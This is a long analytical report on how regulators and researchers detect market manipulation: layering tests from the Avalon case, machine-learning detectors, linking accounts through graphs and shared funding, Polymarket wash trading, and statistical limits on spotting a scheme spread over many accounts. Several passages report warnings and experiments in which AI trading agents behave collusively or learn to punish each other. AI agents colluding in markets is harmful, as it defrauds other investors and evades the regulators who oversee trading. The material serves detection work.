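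The defence also argued that the test could not prove intent. Cote agreed that no expert could testify to a trader's state of mind, and left that question to the jury. She let the jury hear two of Ross's figures that might suggest the loud orders were genuine. The loud orders stayed in the market for an average of 10.18 seconds, and 56.5% of them matched or improved on the best price. Hendershott replied that only 22.1% of loud orders improved on the best price, compared with 61.4% of quiet orders.

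Avalon's expert, Haim Bodek, examined the two sides of eight loops separately and argued that each side was a legitimate strategy. Cote excluded his testimony, comparing the argument to saying that drink-driving must be legal because drinking and driving are both legal. Her reasoning could also apply to a scheme spread over many accounts, but someone would first have to show that the accounts belonged together. In Avalon's case, the accounts were all part of one customer's master account.

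After the jury's verdict, the court ordered Avalon, Fayyer and Pustelnik to pay penalties of $7.5 million each, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2022 (SEC's *Litigation Release No. 25427* (2022)).

### The test on 100 accounts

Suppose the 100 accounts in the running example try something similar. Within one minute, 85 of them each enter a decoy order to buy 20 shares, and the other 15 each enter an order to sell 20 shares. After the 300 shares sell, the 85 accounts cancel their orders.

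| Condition | All 100 accounts together | One account |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell orders | Passes: 85 buy, 15 sell | Fails: one order on one side |
| Finished within 60 seconds | Passes | Passes |
| Imbalance of at least 2 to 1 | Passes: 5.7 to 1 | Nothing to compare |
| Quiet side trades at least 3 times as much | Passes: 300 shares to none | Nothing to compare |
| No late loud orders | Passes | Nothing to compare |

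The software drops each account at the first step, so changing the ratios would make no difference. It can detect the scheme only if it combines the accounts.

A broker could do this for its own customers. If the sellers were spread evenly, each of the ten brokers would have eight or nine of the buyers and one or two of the sellers, and its ten orders together would pass the test. But the broker would have to separate those orders from its other customers' orders, and it would miss schemes like Cerisano's, which usually kept the two sides at different firms. FINRA's monthly reports, however, have a separate category for layering in which the decoy orders come from one firm and the orders that benefit come from another.

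The test still works when the orders are smaller, because its main thresholds are ratios. An account that enters four decoy orders of 20 shares each and sells 20 shares has an imbalance of four to one, the same as if every order were a hundred times larger.

### A test for manipulation by real trades

Hendershott's test depends on an imbalance between orders that trade and orders that don't, so it is poorly suited to open-market manipulation. The SEC used a second expert, Neil Pearson, for Avalon's trading in shares and options. He looked for occasions when a group of traders held shares and options in the same company at the same time and closed both positions by the end of the day. He found 796, and in 636 of them the timing and direction of the options trades fitted the alleged scheme.

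While Avalon was building its share positions, it accounted on average for about half of all trading in the stock, but less than 3% of the day's volume. The price then tended to return to its earlier level, which would be unusual if news had caused the move. In 20 randomly chosen cases, Avalon made $224,231 on its options. Pearson calculated that it would have lost $411,429 if it had opened those positions at the prices available before it traded the shares.

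Together, the 100 accounts could reach a similar share, such as the 60% of a half-minute's trading estimated earlier, but each account's share would be only 0.6%. A threshold low enough to flag that would also flag many ordinary small investors.

### What machine learning adds

A fixed rule can treat otherwise identical trading very differently when the imbalance is 2.1 to 1 rather than 1.9 to 1. A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature and which combinations matter. A modest imbalance might count for little by itself but a lot when the trader also cancels orders quickly and the price then reverses.

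Anomaly detectors learn what normal trading looks like and give higher scores to trading that differs from it, so they don't need examples of manipulation. But unusual trading is often legal, as when a pension fund sells a large holding, and an account that buys 20 shares and does nothing else is unlikely to get a high score.

Other models process orders as a sequence. They can learn to distinguish decoys followed by a sale and a burst of cancellations from the same orders spread randomly over a minute.

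By January 2022, FINRA had replaced 11 of its rule-based tests for manipulation with eight deep-learning models. FINRA's developers treated the task as image recognition. They reasoned that if an analyst could see from a chart why trading was suspicious, a model should be able to learn to recognise it too. Staff still reviewed everything the models flagged. C.K. Chow, who led the data scientists, said checking the models was harder than checking the old rules because there was no written rule to compare with the code.

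Other regulators are also adopting AI. CFTC chairman Michael Selig has said his agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, December 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication.

### How accurate one detector was

Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested detectors on one day of orders in Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares from January 2015. The data contained no reported manipulation, so they added artificial schemes, each with one real order and 10 to 15 decoys on the other side of the order book, spread over five price levels.

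One study's best system used two programs. The first, a neural network, condensed 25 consecutive market events into a short list of numbers. It learned both to reconstruct the original data from those numbers and to give manipulated sequences numbers far from those of normal ones. The second program learned only from normal sequences and scored how much each new sequence differed from them.

The test set had 66,524 orders, of which 3,350 (5%) were manipulated. The system found 95.2% of the manipulated orders (its recall), but only 40.2% of the orders it flagged were manipulated (its precision). It therefore flagged about 3,190 manipulated orders and about 4,740 normal ones. Precision would be lower in a market where manipulated orders were rarer.

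Lin and Yang compared how well six neural networks detected decoy orders, using a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. In a simpler setup, five of the six did worse when the decoys were spread over five price levels than when they were all at one. The best system scored 0.675 overall, but only 0.451 for manipulation away from the best price.

### Why labels are scarce

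The study's training data contained only 388 orders labelled as manipulated among more than 1.2 million, but using those labels improved the network behind the best system from 0.260 to 0.508 on the same features. Labels have also been scarce in FINRA's work with real data. Chow called this a limiting factor and said that his team sometimes had to search for more examples or construct them.

Labels are scarce partly because each one requires a judgement about intent. For open-market manipulation, even two identical sets of trades may need different labels if the traders' intent differed. An analyst may misjudge intent, and a court can take years to reach a finding.

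Large collections of labels tend to have another weakness. Hendershott's 675,504 loops would be more than enough to train a model, but they all came from one firm, Avalon, and he selected them with a formula. A model trained on them could learn Avalon's habits and Hendershott's thresholds without learning to recognise layering by anyone else. Similarly, a model trained on orders labelled using a written definition of spoofing may only learn to reproduce the definition.

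FINRA's analysts review what the models flag, and the results help its data scientists choose new training examples, which should reduce familiar false alarms. But these reviews can't provide examples of schemes that never raise an alert, so the models could keep missing them. FINRA partly makes up for this by using suspicious cases that brokers, exchanges and other regulators send in.

### Recognising a new scheme

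A high score on artificial manipulation mainly shows that a detector can recognise manipulation generated by its designers' method. In Lin and Yang's data, a whole scheme took less than a second. Avalon's loud orders lasted more than ten seconds on average, and the trader in the Cabela's example spent 21 seconds just entering the decoys. The detector's score doesn't show whether it would also recognise such slow layering.

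Past cases are more realistic, but they mostly show how people manipulated markets before AI agents were available. A learning agent may arrive at a pattern that no human trader used, and the pattern may change when the agent's supplier updates the model. An anomaly detector has a better chance of detecting a new pattern, provided the trading is unusual enough. But if the detector keeps learning from recent data that includes the scheme, it can start to classify the scheme as normal and miss it.

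Lin and Yang's detector has one advantage over Hendershott's test when a scheme uses many accounts. Splitting the same orders among 100 accounts would not change its score, because its input consists of prices, sizes and times, with no account numbers. If it flagged the decoys, however, it would identify only a suspicious moment in the stock, and investigators would still have to work out which orders placed at that moment belonged together.

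## How surveillance links accounts that act together

Surveillance can link accounts by who controls them or by how they trade. Identity linkage uses details such as a shared owner, bank account, device or address. Behavioural linkage uses orders that match in time, size, stock or reaction to price more often than chance would explain. Investigators usually need both, because a shared bank account isn't evidence of manipulation, and matching orders don't show who controls the accounts.

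### Shared owners, money and devices

CAT's customer IDs connect accounts that one person holds in their own name. When accounts are in different names, investigators need other details, most of which only the broker has.

| Shared detail | What it suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account that supplied the money | One person paid for the trading | Relatives share their finances |
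| Phone or computer | One person logs in to several accounts | A couple shares a laptop |
| Internet address | The orders come from one place | The customers share a home, an office or an agent supplier |
| Home address or phone number | The owners know each other | They live together |

AI agents make internet addresses less useful as evidence that accounts are linked. A person at home usually connects to a broker from their own address, but an agent that runs on its supplier's servers may connect from the supplier's address. A hundred strangers who use the same product could therefore appear to trade from one place.

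In the running example, each broker could compare these details for only ten accounts, and CAT no longer lets regulators compare them across brokers.

Surveillance can also link accounts whose shares end up in the same place, even if each sale looks ordinary. FINRA reported in December 2025 that suspected nominee accounts were buying shares in the initial public offerings of small companies. Before the price was pumped up, some of these accounts coordinated to sell their shares to foreign omnibus accounts, each of which holds shares for many customers of a foreign firm. A few omnibus accounts could end up with a large part of the shares available to the public.

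### From trades to a graph

To find links in behaviour, analysts often build a graph, a network in which each account is a point (node) and a line (edge) connects accounts that trade alike or with each other. Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, did this for the Finnish company Nokia. Their records covered 1,300 trading days from 1998 to 2003 and identified individual investors by code. Of 164,130 investors, they kept the 11,385 who had traded Nokia on at least 20 days. The method has five steps:

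1. Label each investor's activity on each day as mainly buying, mainly selling, or buying and selling about equally.
2. For every pair of investors, count the days on which a given combination of labels occurred, such as both buying. There are nine combinations.
3. Calculate how likely so many shared days would be by chance, given how often each investor traded.
4. Keep only the links that remain very unlikely after allowing for the number of comparisons.
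5. Search the remaining network for clusters, which have many links inside the group and few to anyone outside it.

Suppose two accounts each buy a stock on 25 of 250 days. If they choose their days independently, they will both buy on an average of

25 × 25 / 250 = 2.5 days

The chance that the two accounts would share 12 or more buying days by coincidence is about one in seven million. But 11,385 investors form nearly 65 million pairs, and testing nine combinations for each pair makes 583 million comparisons, so coincidences this rare would turn up about 80 times. Under the stricter of the two corrections that Tumminello and colleagues used, the two accounts would need to share 15 buying days to be linked.

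The researchers found many clusters whose members traded on the same days and in the same direction. They didn't investigate why, but suggested the investors might be using very similar strategies. A later study, *Patterns of trading profiles at the Nordic Stock Exchange* (2015), linked 576 Nokia investors under the strict correction and 1,518 under a looser one. Neither study was about manipulation, but they show that a search for similar trading could find hundreds of apparently coordinated investors long before AI trading agents were on sale.

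### Allowing for shared news

The chance calculation treats all days alike, but many investors trade on the day a company reports its earnings. Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025) tried to allow for this in *Needles in a haystack*, a study of about 2.9 million trades by executives, directors and large shareholders of US companies. These insiders are usually allowed to trade their own company's shares, but not on important information that the public lacks.

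Jaeger and colleagues scored each pair of insiders at a company from 0 to 1. A trade that the other insider matched on the same day counted as 1, and each day of delay subtracted one seventh. They linked a pair only if its score was above 0.8, both insiders had made at least eight trades, and their trades overlapped in at least four separate weeks.

They then compared the network with two artificial versions of the data. In the first, they scattered each insider's trades at random over the days when companies typically allow insiders to trade. In the second, they kept the date of every trade but shuffled the names within each company and quarter. If ten directors buy after good news, the shuffled data still contain all ten purchases, so two directors stand out only if they match each other more often than they match their colleagues.

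The results included two clusters of family members who consistently traded together. This suggests that the method can find people who are connected, but relatives may coordinate for lawful reasons, and the researchers had no list of proven offenders to check the results against.

The same method could work on the 100 accounts, using minutes instead of weeks. Shuffling would remove similarity that comes from news everyone reacts to, but not similarity among customers of one agent product, because they would still match each other more closely than they matched other investors.

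### Wash trading on Polymarket

Edges can also represent trades between two accounts, which is more useful for finding wash trades. The best-measured example comes from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Polymarket did not check users' identities or charge trading fees. Many users expected it to give free tokens to active traders, so they had a reason to inflate their volume.

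*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses every trade from November 2022 to October 2025, covering 29 billion contracts worth $15.5 billion. It starts from the observation that wash traders repeatedly open and close positions. Honest market makers do this too, but they trade with a wide range of accounts, while wash traders trade mainly with one another.

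Each wallet's starting score is the share of its volume in markets where it closed its position at least once. The program then updates the score repeatedly:

new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners)

The more a wallet trades with a partner, the more weight that partner gets in the average. If two wallets trade only with each other and close every position, both start at 1 and stay there. A market maker that closes every position also starts at 1, but suppose its customers trade only with it and start at 0 because they buy and hold. After enough updates, the market maker's score settles at two thirds and the customers' scores at one third.

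For each market, the program chose a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separated wallets trading among themselves from all other wallets. It flagged a trade only if both wallets scored above the threshold. If no threshold gave a clean separation, it flagged nothing. This happened in the largest markets, on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win the 2024 presidential election. The research firm Chaos Labs had earlier concluded that about a third of trading on that election was probably wash trading, so the two methods gave different results for Polymarket's most heavily traded event.

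Sirolly and colleagues flagged nearly 25% of all volume and 14% of about 1.3 million wallets. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October 2025. Across the whole period, they flagged 45% of volume in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. With a fixed threshold, they would have flagged 18% of all volume at 0.99 and 29% at 0.9.

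### How the researchers checked the result

Nobody has a list of the actual wash trades on Polymarket. When the study came out, Fortune (2025) noted that the researchers called their figures estimates. The researchers did test these estimates against evidence that the scoring method had not used.

The most convincing check was to look for common funding. Polymarket runs on a public blockchain, so the researchers could trace direct payments between wallets. In October 2024, one wallet sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours, and the money then reached a network of 1,028 wallets. These wallets traded 792 million contracts, almost entirely with one another, for a combined loss of $511. The method had flagged 99.9% of the trading within this network.

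Profits and losses provided further evidence. In a cluster of 514 wallets that the researchers called "Fantasy", the average wallet gained or lost $17,134, but the whole cluster gained only $1,347. The individual results almost cancelled out, as they would if one person owned both sides of the trades.

| Cluster | Wallets | Contracts traded | Combined profit or loss | Internal trading flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
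| Funded from one wallet | 1,028 | 792 million | −$511 | 99.9% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109 million | +$1,347 | 94.4% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | 188 million | −$9,873 | 90.9% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 933 million | −$64,160 | 93.3% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 82 million | +$1,469 | 8.7% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21 million | −$2,419 | 0% |

The method almost completely missed the last two clusters, because their trading did not fit its assumption that wash traders regularly close their positions. An older method, which looks for groups of trades that leave everyone's holdings unchanged, found 72% of the trading within TwoTrade but almost none within Lander or TenChar. Using several methods together would therefore catch more than using one.

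Timing and price, which the score also does not use, were consistent with its results. Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of those with high scores typically closed positions within a minute, compared with 6% of those with low scores.

These checks leave the rate of false alarms unknown. Sirolly and colleagues found some of the clusters by starting from wallets they already suspected, and chose some of their settings by looking at markets with obviously strange trading. The high percentages in the table show that the method can find large, self-contained groups, but not how many of the other flagged wallets were innocent. The researchers also expect wash traders to adapt if an exchange adopts the method, so they make the starting score replaceable, for instance with one based on how quickly a wallet reuses its money.

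*Whether Is Not When* (2026), by other researchers, applied the same method to a smaller set of Polymarket contracts and flagged 13.8% of the volume. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) looked only for wallets that traded with themselves or immediately reversed a trade with the same partner, and it flagged less than 1% of volume in the typical market. The studies cover different markets, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a search limited to self-trades and pairs will miss schemes that involve hundreds of wallets.

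More detailed data can also reduce the number of suspected cases. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of meme coins (cryptocurrencies that trade mostly on jokes and publicity), used prices and volumes to identify 3,264 possible cases of wash trading. After checking individual transactions, it found strong evidence for only 1,014 of them.

If the 100 accounts in the running example were wash trading, this approach might work well. They make up 1% of the stock's volume, so by chance they should trade only about 100 of their 10,000 daily shares with each other. A much higher figure would be suspicious. But if they placed decoy orders or bought together from accounts outside the group, they might never trade with each other, and only the similarity of their orders would link them.

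### Links outside the trading data

Some schemes depend on persuading other people to buy. According to McGuireWoods, FINRA has seen more pump-and-dump schemes that combine nominee accounts with recruitment on social media. In these schemes, the posts may be easier to link than the trades.

*AIMM* (Neela, 2025) proposes a daily risk score for each stock that combines Reddit posts with price and volume. One part of the score measures coordination by comparing up to 200 posts about a stock and calculating the share of pairs with nearly identical wording. If 40 of 200 posts came from one template, they would account for 780 of the 19,900 pairs, or about 4%. The measure could miss posts that make the same claim in different words.

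The evidence that the score works is weak. Neela could not get historical Reddit data, so he generated artificial data to match published descriptions of past events. The test set had 33 days of trading in individual stocks, of which only three counted as manipulation. The system flagged GameStop 22 days before its price peaked in January 2021, but the artificial data were designed to resemble that episode, so this isn't a fair test of early warning.

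Competition authorities have more experience detecting coordination from numerical data. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the statistical screens these authorities use. In electricity markets, regulators check whether bids cluster and whether several producers hold back capacity at the same time. In public contracts, they check how bids are spread and whether firms take turns winning. Some screens remain useful when only a few bidders collude, which matters for detecting a scheme hidden among honest traders.

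Idowu and colleagues propose similar screens for AI agents, followed by a closer audit of any group that a screen flags. They also note that developers can easily copy or modify an agent. An agent's record may therefore end when its developer releases a slightly different version. The existing screens were built for markets with few sellers and regular auctions, so they would be harder to use on a stock with thousands of traders who come and go.

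### What regulators and brokers run in 2026

FINRA's monthly reports already cover some layering that is split between firms, but brokers often do less with their own data. According to McGuireWoods, FINRA still faults brokers for limited reviews across customers and products, so a broker could miss a link between two accounts even if it held both.

Several authorities are adding AI to their market surveillance. South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service announced on 20 August that it had built its own system to detect unfair cryptocurrency trading in real time. Faridi (2026) reports in *South Korea Deploys AI Enabled System To Detect Crypto Market Manipulation* that the system combines generative AI with machine learning and is meant to help staff monitor thousands of tokens. Such announcements show what agencies want to do, but they aren't evidence that the systems can link accounts accurately.

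Some brokers are exploring agents that monitor trading alerts and pass on possible problems faster than existing processes, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. Others are considering agents that devise strategies and place orders. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

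Some brokers may already be seeing coordinated agents. *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* (Koltsova, June 2026) reports that dealing desks at retail brokers had noticed the "same timing, same size, same reaction to price" in apparently unrelated accounts. These brokers offer contracts for difference, which are bets on price changes, and often take the other side of a customer's bet. They therefore watch for customers who exploit delays or errors in their prices, which would cost the broker money but isn't necessarily market manipulation.

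The report is also anecdotal. Koltsova, who works in marketing, names no broker and gives no number of accounts, and the illustrations came from the vendor Brokerpilot. Still, the article sensibly recommends checking whether several accounts respond in the same predictable way to a particular event, such as a sudden widening of the gap between bid and ask. Matching responses might reveal that the accounts use the same program, but would not show that they have the same controller.

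### When strangers use the same model

Customers who use the same model may trade alike without knowing each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often language-model agents made the same mistakes when answering 50 forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of two agents was 0.68 if they used the same model and 0.40 if they used different ones. The study converted this into a number of independent forecasters:

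N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents with the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, 100 would be worth about 1.5.

If the 100 trading agents' choices were as strongly correlated as these errors, the calculation in the section on how agents learn would give a typical net order of about 1,650 shares, compared with 200 for independent agents. Customers' differing instructions should weaken the correlation, but even a much weaker correlation would stand out in a test that assumed independence.

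Accounts can behave alike even when they use AI models from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from the same company. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites experiments in which shared prompts made agents' trades more alike, and in which agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. A product label on each order, as in India, would therefore explain only some of the innocent similarity.

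If 100 accounts use the same agent, investigators should compare them with that agent's other customers rather than with all investors. Suppose the agent has 50,000 customers, and these 100 buy in the same minute far more often than the rest. The shared model alone would not explain that pattern, though the 100 might still have copied the same instructions from a website. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of correlation across whole populations of models, which could supply the baseline for this comparison. For trading, regulators would first need records of which accounts use which model, and they don't have them.

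### Telling a common controller from a common model

Common funding is the best-supported way to distinguish one operator with many accounts from many customers using the same model, since those customers have no reason to share a bank account. On Polymarket, Sirolly and colleagues used it to confirm a network they had also found through its trades. In Harsh Patel's case, bank records connected accounts in two other people's names. But failing to find common funding doesn't prove that accounts are independent. Sirolly and colleagues could not trace money that passed through large crypto exchanges, including the first money sent to the wallet behind the 1,028-wallet network.

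Another sign of coordination is that the trades make sense only when the accounts are considered together. In the layering example from the previous section, 85 accounts place decoys and earn nothing, while 15 accounts sell at a better price. If this happens repeatedly, with the same accounts in the same roles, the 85 owners have no obvious reason to take part. A shared model might explain why 100 agents all buy at once, but it doesn't explain well why the same agents keep helping others at their own expense.

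The evidence for this test is fairly good. O'Brien's helper accounts lost money while his winner accounts gained, and the gains and losses within the Fantasy cluster almost cancelled out. But both examples also had other evidence of common control, and researchers would still need to measure how often unconnected AI agents produce such a pattern by chance. The test is also less useful for open-market manipulation, where all 100 accounts might buy just before the close. Each would appear to make the same ordinary trade, and the reason they act together might be a contract held elsewhere.

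A third approach is to see how the accounts respond when conditions change. Suppose a broker suspends the accounts that place the decoys. If one operator runs the scheme, the selling accounts may stop as well, or new accounts may take over the decoys. Agents working for unconnected customers would have no reason to react, except to any effect the suspension had on the price. Artur Khachatryan's trading allegedly shifted in a similar way, moving from one account to another as his broker restricted them.

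Experiments give this approach some support. When Dou and colleagues forced one trained agent to trade more aggressively, the other responded only in the market where the two had learned to punish each other. The response showed that their strategies depended on each other, but the agents had no common controller, so a response alone can't show that agents share one. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) makes a related distinction between agents that act alike by default and agents that do so because the situation rewards it, and separately owned agents could do either.

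A regulator can look for linked accounts by comparing trading before and after events it didn't cause, such as an outage at one broker or an update to one supplier's model. If an outage stops 50 of 100 suspect accounts, and the other 50 immediately change their orders while similar customers elsewhere trade as usual, investigators have good reason to ask who controls the accounts. A regulator can't freely create such disruptions in a live market to see which accounts react, because doing so would harm other investors.

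## How small a scheme can be and still be found

Before investigators can ask who controls a group of accounts, surveillance has to pick out the group from a far larger number of innocent customers. The idealised calculations below show roughly how strong the signs must be. They assume a million accounts, of which 100 belong to a scheme, and scores that follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). They also treat the scheme as fixed, though schemes can adapt to detectors. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) cites research that models how each side adjusts to the other.

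### False alarms when schemes are rare

Suppose a detector examines each account separately. It flags 90% of scheme accounts and only 1% of innocent ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 0.9% of the alerts point to a scheme account. An analyst who reviewed 20 a day would need about two years to finish them and would find a scheme account about once every six days.

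Catching more of the scheme's accounts hardly improves the accuracy of the alerts. Even if a detector flagged all 100 of them, only 1% of its alerts would be right. If it instead wrongly flagged only one innocent account in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms, and 90% of its alerts would be right. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer intrusions. He concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system, and that the rate it needs, around one in 100,000, may be unattainable.

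The alerts are still a reasonable starting point for a second test, because they raise the chance that a flagged account belongs to the scheme from one in 10,000 to about one in 112.

### Noticing a group and naming its members

An analyst can also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert. Suppose innocent accounts have scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scheme accounts have scores that average m with the same standard deviation. For example, if innocent accounts cancel an average of 20 orders a day, with a standard deviation of 5, an m of 2 means that scheme accounts cancel an average of 30.

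The detector in the table corresponds to an m of about 3.6 and a threshold of 2.3. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would leave about three innocent accounts and 19 scheme accounts flagged. Most alerts would then be right, but the detector would miss four-fifths of the scheme.

When m is only 2, the highest scores reveal little about the scheme. The top score among the 100 scheme accounts would typically be about 4.5, while the top score among the innocent ones would be about 4.9. The overall average doesn't help either, because the scheme adds only 200 to the sum of all the scores, and chance alone typically shifts that sum by 1,000.

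A method called higher criticism looks for a small excess of high scores. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many thresholds:

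√N × (F − p) / √(p(1 − p))

N is the number of accounts, p is the chance that an innocent account scores above the threshold, and F is the share of accounts that actually score above it. The result is the excess of F over p in standard deviations, and the method keeps the largest value.

Donoho and Jin proved that this works wherever the best possible test would, provided N is very large. To find the limit, they write the scheme's share of all accounts as N^−β. Here the share is one in 10,000, so β is 2/3. For a β between 1/2 and 3/4, noticing that some group exists requires

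m = √(2 × (β − 1/2) × ln N) ≈ 2.1

Naming most of its members is much harder. The boundary for that, which Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, show on the same diagram, is

m = √(2 × β × ln N) ≈ 4.3

Between these values, a regulator could in principle know that a group exists without reliably identifying its members. It could then justify a closer look at the market, but not action against any particular customer.

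Both boundaries are exact only as N grows without limit. With a million accounts, the change is more gradual, as the expected number of scores above 4.5 shows:

| m | Innocent accounts | Scheme accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 3.0 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4.3 | 3.4 | 42 |

At an m of 2.1, the scheme adds less than one high-scoring account, which nobody would notice. At 3, there are about ten high scores in total, and chance alone would produce that many only about three times in 1,000. Detecting 100 accounts reliably therefore requires an m closer to 3. Donoho and Jin's simulations with a million scores separated the two cases well at an m of about 2, but those simulations contained 1,000 signals, ten times as many as here. Identifying members is also imperfect at its boundary, an m of 4.3, where a threshold of 4 would list about 62 scheme accounts and 32 innocent ones.

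### What linkage adds

Now suppose that links between accounts, such as those found with graph methods, have already narrowed the search to 10,000 candidate groups of 100, one of which is the scheme. An analyst can add up the 100 scores in each group and divide by 10, the square root of the group's size. Innocent groups still average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but the scheme's group averages 10m. To stand out among 10,000 groups, it needs a score of about

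√(2 × ln 10,000) ≈ 4.3

so m has to be only 0.43. In the cancellation example, the scheme accounts would each have to cancel about two extra orders a day, compared with 21 when the analyst has to pick them out one by one. *Cluster detection in networks using percolation* (2011) calls this kind of test a scan and describes it as near-optimal in a wide range of settings. At exactly 0.43, the scheme's group would exceed 4.3 only half the time. An m of 0.56 would raise that to 90%.

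The gain from scoring accounts as a group depends on having a short list of groups to test. There are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 accounts from a million, and some innocent combinations would have very high scores by chance. If an analyst tried them all, the score needed to flag a group would rise to about 45. Its accounts would then have to average about 4.5 each, which is no better than examining accounts individually.

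Linkage can therefore help more than a better single-account detector in identifying a scheme's members. Without linkage, a detector would have to be ten times as sensitive to do as well. More data could provide that sensitivity, but sensitivity grows only with the square root of the number of independent days, so it would take 100 trading days, or nearly five months.

Detection also depends on whether accounts are linked across brokers. If each of the ten brokers sorted its 100,000 customers into groups of ten, it would need an m of about 1.4 to find its own part of the scheme. Linking accounts across brokers lowers that figure to 0.43.

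Real links would be less accurate. If the best candidate group contained 50 scheme accounts and 50 unrelated accounts, the required m would double to 0.86. The links must also come from different evidence than the scores. If analysts grouped accounts because they all cancelled many orders, some innocent groups would also have high cancellation scores.

### Trading in step

Accounts that trade in step can give themselves away even if each has an ordinary average score. *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample* (2012) represents a correlated group in this way:

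score = √ρ × V + √(1 − ρ) × Y

Here ρ is the correlation between any two members, V is a random influence that they share and that changes each period, and Y is the account's own variation. With a correlation of 0.1, V typically shifts every member by about 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction. These shifts cancel out over time, so an investigator who averages each account's scores will find nothing. Comparing pairs of accounts period by period reveals the shared influence.

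In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin hid correlated groups among 1,000 simulated variables with 500 observations each. The groups ranged from five members with a correlation of 0.25 to 135 members with a correlation of 0.05. Applying higher criticism to all roughly 500,000 pairs of variables gave satisfactory detection in every case.

A trading day contains 780 half-minutes, so an investigator could collect 500 observations in less than a day. But an account that places only a few orders would be inactive in nearly all of them, and the investigator would learn much less from its record than from the simulated data. A million accounts also form 500 billion pairs, so far more pairs could look coordinated by chance.

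### When innocent accounts also move together

The calculation for linked groups assumed that innocent accounts behave independently. If a shared model makes their scores rise and fall together, the standard deviation of an innocent group's score grows from 1 to √(1 + 99ρ), the same factor that applied to the agents' net orders earlier.

| Correlation among innocent accounts | Standard deviation of group score | m needed |
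|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the advantage of linkage. Larger groups would not restore it, because the shared part of their members' behaviour doesn't average out. For the same reason, 100 forecasters using one model were worth hardly more than ten. Among the seven language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the shared part was about half of a single model's variance.

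Other measurements suggest that the correlation could be high. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily buy and sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, 97% of the calls were unanimous buys. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models statistically equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. But the dataset doesn't count "hold" as a call, and Claude made 1,109 calls while Gemini made 685, so the models probably agreed less about whether to trade.

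*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. People's errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so independence would be a poor assumption even without AI. But Ren and colleagues cite experiments at the Federal Reserve in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects did. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

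We don't know which row of the table applies, because similar forecasts needn't lead to orders at the same time. Comparing each account only with others that use the same model would recover some of the lost sensitivity.

### The volume that a price move needs

A scheme based on real trades also has to buy or sell enough shares to move the price. On average, a large order moves the price by about

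Y × σ × √(Q / V)

where σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price change), Q is the size of the order, V is the day's volume, and Y is a constant of around 1. This is the square-root law of price impact. For a stock with 2% volatility, a 0.2% move requires √(Q / V) to be 0.1, so Q is 1% of the day's volume. In the running example, that is 10,000 shares for a move of four cents. Half the move would take only a quarter of the shares.

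The best evidence for the square-root law comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) examined every account's trading in all liquid stocks there over nearly eight years and found an average exponent of 0.489, close to one half. Estimates of Y vary much more. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) studied Apple shares and had to infer from anonymous data which trades belonged to the same large order.

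| Estimate of Y | Value | Volume needed for a 0.2% move |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1 | 1% |
| Sato and Kanazawa, average across stocks | 0.84 | 1.4% |
| Sato and Kanazawa, average across traders | 1.50 | 0.4% |
| Vasaikar, before correcting for bias | 0.69 | 2.1% |
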